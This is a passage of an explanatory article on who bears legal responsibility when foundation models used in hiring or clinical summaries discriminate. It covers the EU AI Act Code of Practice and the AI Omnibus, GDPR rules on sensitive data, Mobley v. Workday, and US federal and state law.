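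CDT also found that the draft left companies building applications poorly informed. It required model developers to document how they looked for identifiable biases in their data, but did not require them to share this with their customers. The draft included a general promise to pass on whatever customers needed to understand the model's limits, but CDT thought this was too weak to solve the problem.

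Other organisations shared these concerns. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, opposed making fundamental rights assessments voluntary. Gaia Marcus, who directed the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle that contains one. The comparison works for faults that cause harm in almost any application, but not for a bias that causes harm only in some applications.

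### What the final Code still requires

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only harmful manipulation comes close to covering discrimination, since it includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics.

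Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, in three steps:

1. They list the risks that their model could pose. The Code gives examples that they "will draw upon", and non-discrimination is one of them.
2. They analyse the nature and possible sources of each risk. The sources include "discriminatory bias" in the model and the number of people and businesses that use it.
3. They decide which risks are systemic, using the same conditions as the Act's definition.

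This is firmer than the third draft, which offered non-discrimination only for potential consideration. A signatory must now consider it, but can still drop it at the last step by concluding that bias is not specific to the most advanced models. If the signatory decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must test the model for it, estimate the risk, judge whether it is acceptable and reduce it if not. It must always take these steps for the four named risks.

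The duty to report serious incidents is another route. As CDT pointed out, these include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But a report comes after the harm, and only if somebody notices it. The logistics company might never discover why its screener rejects certain applicants, and the developer doesn't see the decisions.

### Delays and sensitive data

The duties for model developers have applied since 2 August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, which the drafters had referred to, were due to follow on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, however, the EU adopted an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for systems used in employment, education and credit assessment by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The Act will not take full effect until 2028.

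This weakens the drafters' reason for removing discrimination from the list. Until December 2027, the logistics company has no duties under Articles 9 and 10, while the model's developer can decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk. The company must still obey European and national discrimination law, which forbids unequal treatment whatever tool an employer uses. Those laws let a rejected applicant complain, but they don't specify how a company must test a screener before using it.

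The Omnibus also makes some bias tests easier. To calculate an impact ratio by ethnic origin, a company has to know its applicants' ethnic origin. The GDPR treats this as sensitive data, along with religion, health and sexual orientation, and forbids companies to process it unless an exception applies. (Sex and age are not on that list.) A company could therefore avoid recording the information that would show whether it discriminated.

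The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. According to ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here*, the amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and broadened it. The permission now also covers providers and deployers of other systems and models, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so a foundation-model developer can use it too.

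The provider of a high-risk system may use the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice. It must restrict re-use, protect the data with up-to-date security and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The Commission had proposed a looser standard, but the law firm Cooley reports that lawmakers restored the strict necessity requirement.

How much Article 4a permits will depend on what regulators consider necessary. The logistics company could run a paired-résumé audit with invented applicants, which uses no one's sensitive data. But such an audit can miss an adverse impact, and the company could reasonably argue that synthetic data can't replace the selection rates of real applicants. Article 4a allows the company to check those rates but does not require it to.

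### Suing the software vendor in the United States

In American employment law, responsibility starts with the employer. The main test of whether it extends beyond the employer is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a company whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

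Workday did not employ Mobley or offer him any of these jobs. But the federal statutes on employment discrimination define an employer to include its agents, and Mobley argued that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed this theory to proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as an agent if, as the complaint alleged, employers had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others.

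The theory does not cover every supplier. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by a rule the employer entered only carries out the employer's decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in deciding who should advance. Lin rejected his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. His disparate impact claims survived, so he does not have to prove that anyone at Workday meant to exclude him.

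On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin refused most of Workday's request to dismiss recent additions to the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws did not apply when it screened people outside the state for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that the laws could apply because Workday had allegedly taken part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that she called the company's position "odd" because it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world.

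Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. The federal Americans with Disabilities Act forbids discrimination against disabled people. In the example of the two models, one of which marked applicants down for career breaks, the logistics company could face the same kind of claim from any applicant who had stopped working because of illness. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it.

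None of these rulings establishes that Workday's software discriminates. At this stage, a judge asks whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true. Workday denies the claims and says that its tools consider only job qualifications, that it tests them for harm to protected groups, and that they do not make hiring decisions. The last point also matters to the agency theory, because Workday can hardly be liable as an agent for a task that employers never delegated to it.

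The case concerns a vendor that supplies screening software to employers. No one in it is suing a foundation model's developer over what the model learned in pretraining.

### Federal retreat and state law

The claims against Workday rely on disparate impact, which the federal government has been trying to abandon. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority and to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department went further with an opinion in June 2026, as did the EEOC when it decided in December to rescind the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule.

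An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. Applicants can therefore still bring their own adverse impact claims, as Mobley has done, but the agency that enforces the law is less likely to help them. This makes private lawsuits and state laws more important. If California law applies to everyone a California vendor screens, an applicant in Ohio can bring a claim under it regardless of federal policy.

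Private lawsuits are a weak substitute for enforcement by an agency. Claims Journal reports that there has been little litigation over these tools, even though surveys suggest that more than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring. Experts say this may be because many applicants don't know when software has screened them and because cases about new technology are complicated to bring. An applicant also sees only their own rejection, but calculating an impact ratio requires the results of everyone who applied.

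Colorado's 2024 AI law divided responsibility between developers and deployers of high-risk systems, requiring both to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including hiring. The law was to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026 while lawmakers continued to argue over its contents. The 2024 text may be out of date, so anyone relying on the law will need the current version.

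### What falls between developer and user

If the logistics company's model understands one group's way of writing less well and scores those applicants lower, the company can't remove that bias by designing its system differently. Hiding names won't help, and having another model rewrite every application could introduce new errors.

In the EU, once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to manage this risk only as far as it reasonably can. The developer will have to consider discrimination if it has signed the Code and its model is advanced enough, but may decide that the bias is not systemic. Both could then meet their duties under the AI Act while the applicants continued to lose interviews. The applicants could still bring a discrimination claim against the company, which chose to use the model but may know little about how it works.

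The gap could be wider for the clinic company. If its summaries do not count as high-risk, Articles 9 and 10 will never apply to them, even if the summaries leave out more symptoms when patients speak halting English. Fine-tuning might make the company responsible for the modified model, but the Code's drafters thought these duties should cover only the modification. Any responsibility for a weakness already in the model would remain with the developer.

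In the United States, the logistics company is responsible for its own hiring, and a vendor that screens applicants for it may be liable as its agent. To hold the foundation model's developer liable under the theory in *Mobley*, an applicant would probably have to show that an employer had delegated part of its hiring to the developer, which may not know that anyone is using its model to screen applicants.
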